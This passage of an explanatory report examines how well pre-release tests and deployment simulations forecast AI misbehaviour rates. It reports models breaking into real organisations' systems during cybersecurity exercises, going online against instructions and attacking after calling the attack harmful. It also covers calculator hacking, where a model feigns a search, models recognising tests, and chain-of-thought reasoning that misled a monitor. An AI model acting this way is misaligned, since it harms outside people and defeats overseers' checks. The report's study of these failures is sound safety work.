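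In 6 of 9 categories, the simulation outperformed rates estimated from the challenging prompts (p = 0.047). Because the team corrected an error in those estimates after seeing the outcomes, it does not treat this result as confirmatory.

Combining simulated rates with the previous model's real rate might work better than using either alone. The simulated harassment rate was 37.6 per 100,000 for GPT-5.2 and 36.5 for GPT-5.4, while the real rates were 56.0 and 63.4. The simulation was too low both times, so its error largely cancels when GPT-5.4's simulated rate is divided by GPT-5.2's. Multiplying GPT-5.2's real rate by that ratio gives a forecast of 54 for GPT-5.4, much closer to the real rate than the simulated 36.5. Across the nine categories with published figures, this adjustment would have reduced the average error only from a factor of about 1.5 to about 1.4, and it needs testing on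 releases whose outcomes are still unknown.

### Why the forecast for calculator hacking failed

In calculator hacking, a model uses a web browser tool as a calculator while behaving as though it had run a search. The simulation predicted that this would be about six times rarer in GPT-5.4 than in GPT-5.2, but it was three times as common, so the forecast was 21 times too low. The next four largest errors, ranging from a factor of 2.2 to 3.5, were also underestimates, which are more dangerous than overestimates in a safety forecast.

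To find the cause of such errors, Williams and colleagues ran a second simulation, in which GPT-5.4 answered messages from its own users instead of GPT-5.2's. This splits the error into two parts:

- Environment error is the difference between GPT-5.4's simulated and real replies when the conversations come from the same period. It arises because the simulation does not perfectly reproduce the live service.
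- Conversation error is the difference between GPT-5.4's simulated replies to the old conversations and to the new ones. It arises because people's use of the model changes.

The two parts multiply, so they can cancel. If the environment halves the rate and the old conversations double it, the forecast will be exactly right by luck.

The environment accounted for most of the largest errors. Without it, the worst error would have been a factor of about 2.5 instead of 21. The researchers suspect this was mainly because they generated the simulated replies with different software from the live service. They say they have since corrected this. That is encouraging because a developer can fix its own software but cannot control what users ask. Only forecasts for later releases can show whether the fix worked.

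Simulation is harder when a model acts as an agent, because its behaviour depends on files, websites and other programs that have changed since the original session. Letting an unreleased model act on live systems could also cause the harm the test is meant to forecast. Williams and colleagues therefore had another AI model imitate the tools' responses, using about 120,000 coding sessions by OpenAI employees. At first, when a model was shown a real and a simulated session and asked to pick the real one, it chose the simulated one 11.6% of the time. This rose to 49.5%, close to the 50% expected from guessing, when the imitating model could also consult the original session, the code from that time and records of past tool responses. The simulated misbehaviour rates for GPT-5.4 were also close to the real ones. The study includes forecasts for GPT-5.5 made this way, but does not report outcomes.

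### Changes within one deployment

Even a perfect simulation would have trouble forecasting a single rate, because the rate changes while a model is in use. In a typical category, the rate varied more from week to week within one deployment than between consecutive releases, though the largest changes were between releases. OpenAI also updates its models' standing instructions during a deployment, so the weekly variation does not come from users alone.

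The real rate for GPT-5.4 is an average over two weeks in March 2026, and a different two weeks might have given a different rate. Williams and colleagues sampled old conversations from a long period, and now think the most recent ones might have given better forecasts.

### Forecasts from public conversations

Outside researchers do not have OpenAI's conversations, so the team tested how well they could forecast with public data by repeating the simulation on 100,000 conversations from WildChat, a public collection from 2023 and 2024. The average error rose from a factor of 1.75 to a factor of 2.44. The forecasts were correct about which of two models was better on one kind of misbehaviour 63.9% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

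The WildChat conversations are old, and the sample is small. A category with a rate of 5 per 100,000 would produce only about five cases, and chance could easily make that three or eight. Outsiders usually cannot read a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before it replies. Hiding this reasoning from the graders raised the average error for the dishonesty categories from 2.5 to 3.1, a difference that could be due to chance. WildChat forecasts can give outsiders a rough idea of which problems are common, but they are too imprecise to check a developer's claim that a rate has fallen by a third.

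### When a model recognises a test

Any measurement made before release is misleading if the model behaves differently when it recognises a test. Suppose it recognises a share, a, of the test queries. The test then measures a mixture of two rates:

measured rate = a × rate when it recognises a test + (1 − a) × rate when it does not

Suppose a model misbehaves in 1 in 1,000 replies when it does not recognise that it is being tested, and never when it does. If it recognises 99% of the test queries, the measured rate will be 1 in 100,000, which is 100 times too low. A larger test would make the estimate more precise but would not correct this error.

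Williams and colleagues showed GPT-5.2 complete transcripts and asked whether each came from a test or from real use. It recognized 98.9% to 100% of the transcripts in each of six groups of conventional tests, often from obvious signs such as exam-style questions. It also mistook 5.4% of real conversations for tests, many of them from users who were trying out the model or doing schoolwork. OpenAI reports that it classified 5.1% of simulated conversations as tests.

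A model that can recognise a test when asked may not notice one unprompted, so the researchers also searched the model's chain of thought. In alignment tests, which check whether a model pursues the goals its developers intend, GPT-5.2 explicitly reasoned that it was being tested in 1.2% to 26.8% of samples, compared with 0.018% of real conversations. It reasoned about how someone might be overseeing or grading it in 62% to 76% of alignment samples, compared with 0.12% of real conversations. On all three measures, the simulated conversations were within a factor of 2.6 of real ones.

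This is probably the method's clearest advantage over conventional tests. If a model classifies about 5% of both simulated and real conversations as tests, the effect on its behaviour should be similar in both. But the comparison covers only one model, and later models may detect differences that GPT-5.2 did not.

### Failures too rare for the simulation to contain

A simulation can reveal only failures that occur in its sample. If a failure occurs once in 10 million conversations, a simulation of 1 million has about a 10% chance of containing it. A service with a billion conversations a day would produce 100 such failures daily. OpenAI says that its current simulations cannot measure anything rarer than about 1 in 200,000 messages.

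Somebody must also notice the failure. The third step, the search for new kinds of misbehaviour, would have found calculator hacking before the release of GPT-5.1, the model that introduced it. That was an easy case, because calculator hacking was the most common form of misaligned behaviour in any of the releases. After GPT-5.4's release, a similar search of about 700,000 real conversations found nothing new. This rules out any new kind of misbehaviour more common than about 1 in 35,000, assuming that the search never misses a kind that appears at least ten times and that there are at most ten new kinds to find. Finding calculator hacking weakly supports the first assumption.

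Williams and colleagues suggest oversampling risky conversations and then correcting for it, as in importance sampling. This would not help if a new ability created a danger that no past conversation could have provoked.

### Attacks on real organisations during tests

In July 2026, Anthropic reviewed 141,006 test runs and found three incidents in which Claude models had broken into the systems of real organisations. Its more detailed assessment in September added a fourth. In all four, a model was working on a cybersecurity exercise with a fictional target. It had been told that it had no internet access, but a configuration error had connected it. The incidents involved seven runs and four models, and the most serious involved Claude Mythos 5.

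The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) found a further case on 28 July. AISI's *Incident Report* describes 122 runs of a cybersecurity exercise by seven models, with internet access on and some safety filters off. In 10 of the runs, a model took unsanctioned action against real people or organisations. The investigators counted 19 such actions, 17 by Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. They found no resulting harm.

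OpenAI said that its model went online in both cases in ways its instructions prohibited, according to The Insider's *Исследователи уличили ИИ-агентов Anthropic и OpenAI в создании фальшивых личностей*, which cites Reuters. OpenAI also disclosed that a configuration error at the contractor involved in Anthropic's incidents had connected OpenAI's agents to the internet as well. One of OpenAI's agents had already broken into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data, in July.

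### What earlier tests had indicated

Anthropic writes that its pre-release checks "did not warn us" of misalignment this severe. The checks had produced some weaker signals. Earlier models had shown milder forms of the same two problems: recklessness in pursuit of a task, and a tendency to interpret evidence in whatever way let the model continue.

Anthropic trained two versions of Mythos 5, one of which practised accepting failure on impossible tasks. The version without this practice did slightly worse on alignment tests, but the difference was within the variation Anthropic had seen between training runs. As in a small cohort of soldiers, a real difference was hard to distinguish from chance. Staff also found that version more useful, and Anthropic released it. Anthropic now believes that leaving out the practice was a mistake.

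The larger problem was that the tests covered the wrong situations. Anthropic had never tested models on a cybersecurity exercise that had no permitted solution and gave mixed signs about whether the environment was real. OpenAI's form of deployment simulation would not have covered this either, because it regenerates single replies from past chats, whereas these models worked alone for 10 to 34 hours.

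AISI's earlier findings were mixed. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues) found no confirmed case of any of four models sabotaging safety research, but it tested a different behaviour and did not include Mythos 5. On 21 July, a week before it discovered the incident, AISI reported that models had cheated in all of its cybersecurity evaluations. The report was a relevant warning, but it gave no probability that a model would act against strangers.

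OpenAI wrote down 20 predicted rates for GPT-5.4 in advance, so its forecasts can be scored. Anthropic's assessment cannot be scored in the same way because it cites no earlier estimate of how likely such an incident was. It shows only that the tests had not led the company to expect such an incident.

### Turning incidents into rates

Anthropic's first review covered 141,006 runs and found three incidents involving six runs, or about 1 in 23,500. Its later search covered 481 million transcripts of many kinds and confirmed seven runs in total, or about 1 in 69 million. These rates differ by a factor of nearly 3,000, and neither is the rate that matters, because most of the transcripts came from situations in which such an attack was impossible or pointless. Nobody knows how many resembled the four incidents.

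The cases are not independent. Four of Anthropic's seven runs were attempts at the same exercise, and in all four the AI mistook the same real company for the fictional target. In AISI's evaluation, 9 of Mythos 5's 43 runs (21%) included unsanctioned actions, a count obtained by subtraction. If the runs were independent, the 95% interval would be about 10% to 36%. But some agents found and used what earlier ones had left online, so the true uncertainty is greater. AISI says it cannot yet tell how likely the behaviour is in other settings.

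Repeating an incident in a simulated setting gives more data. Anthropic built an exercise whose only solution lay outside the permitted scope, and Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in 82% of 150 runs. Two newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1, did so in 31% and 33%. These figures are conditional on a situation designed to provoke the behaviour:

rate in real use = how often the situation arises × how often the model misbehaves in it

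If such a situation arises in one task in a thousand, 82% implies about 8 harmful actions in 10,000 tasks. If it arises in one task in a million, the rate is a thousand times lower. The experiment measures only how often the models act harmfully once the situation arises, and even that is uncertain because Anthropic's automated tester was actively trying to provoke misbehaviour. The models also acted harmfully only when they had concluded, correctly, that at least part of the situation was fake. Recognising a test can therefore make a model look either worse or better than it is.

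Replaying a transcript from the middle has a similar limitation, because the resulting attack rate applies only to runs that have already reached that point. In October, Anthropic replayed AISI's incident from one point in a transcript it had chosen because it ended in an attack. Kumari's *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test* reports that Mythos 5 began the attack in 83% of replays, compared with 0% to 13% for three other models.

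Replays are useful for showing how much of a single case was luck. Constellation Research's *Anthropic said Claude hacked three companies* quotes Anthropic's July warning against drawing conclusions from three isolated incidents. In one of them, an unreleased research model recognised that its target was real and stopped. When Anthropic replayed the run from that moment, the model stopped within ten actions only 5.5% of the time.

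Comparisons between models are more reliable than the rates themselves. Mythos 5 did worst in Anthropic's exercise and accounted for nearly all the actions in AISI's evaluation, which also tested other models. However, the previous release's rate would have been a poor forecast of the next one's. In Anthropic's exercise, the share of runs with severe harm was 39% for Claude Opus 4.8, 82% for Mythos 5 and 33% for Mythos 5.1. AISI also reported in September that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra carries out unsanctioned attacks in simulations more often than the company's earlier models.

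### Asking the model what it would do

A simple way to predict misbehaviour would be to ask the model for its own judgement. AISI tested this in a study of the incident, published on 23 October. It gave Mythos 5 a summary of the work so far, then either let it continue or asked whether going ahead would be harmful. According to The Indian Express' *UK’s AI safety institute finds Mythos 5 kept targeting real people*, the model would answer that an attack would be harmful and then attack anyway. Editing the summary to state that the target was a real person with no connection to the test did not lower the attack rate.

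Anthropic found a similar result with its research model. When asked whether it would continue if it knew its target was real, the model indicated in 225 of 300 answers that it would not. In 210 of those cases it carried on with the task, usually by arguing that the target was simulated or by narrowing its plan. Its answers were therefore almost useless as a predictor of its behavior, as were soldiers' denials of suicidal thoughts in the US Army's health assessments.

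A model's reasoning can also mislead the systems that check its behavior. One of Anthropic's monitors, an AI model that reviews transcripts afterwards, flagged only about 1% of Mythos 5's actions in the most serious incident because the chain of thought led it to conclude that the environment was simulated. With the chain of thought removed, it flagged about 50%. OpenAI's graders also read the chain of thought when they look for dishonesty. If similar reasoning misled them, the forecast would look accurate even though both it and the count after release were too low.
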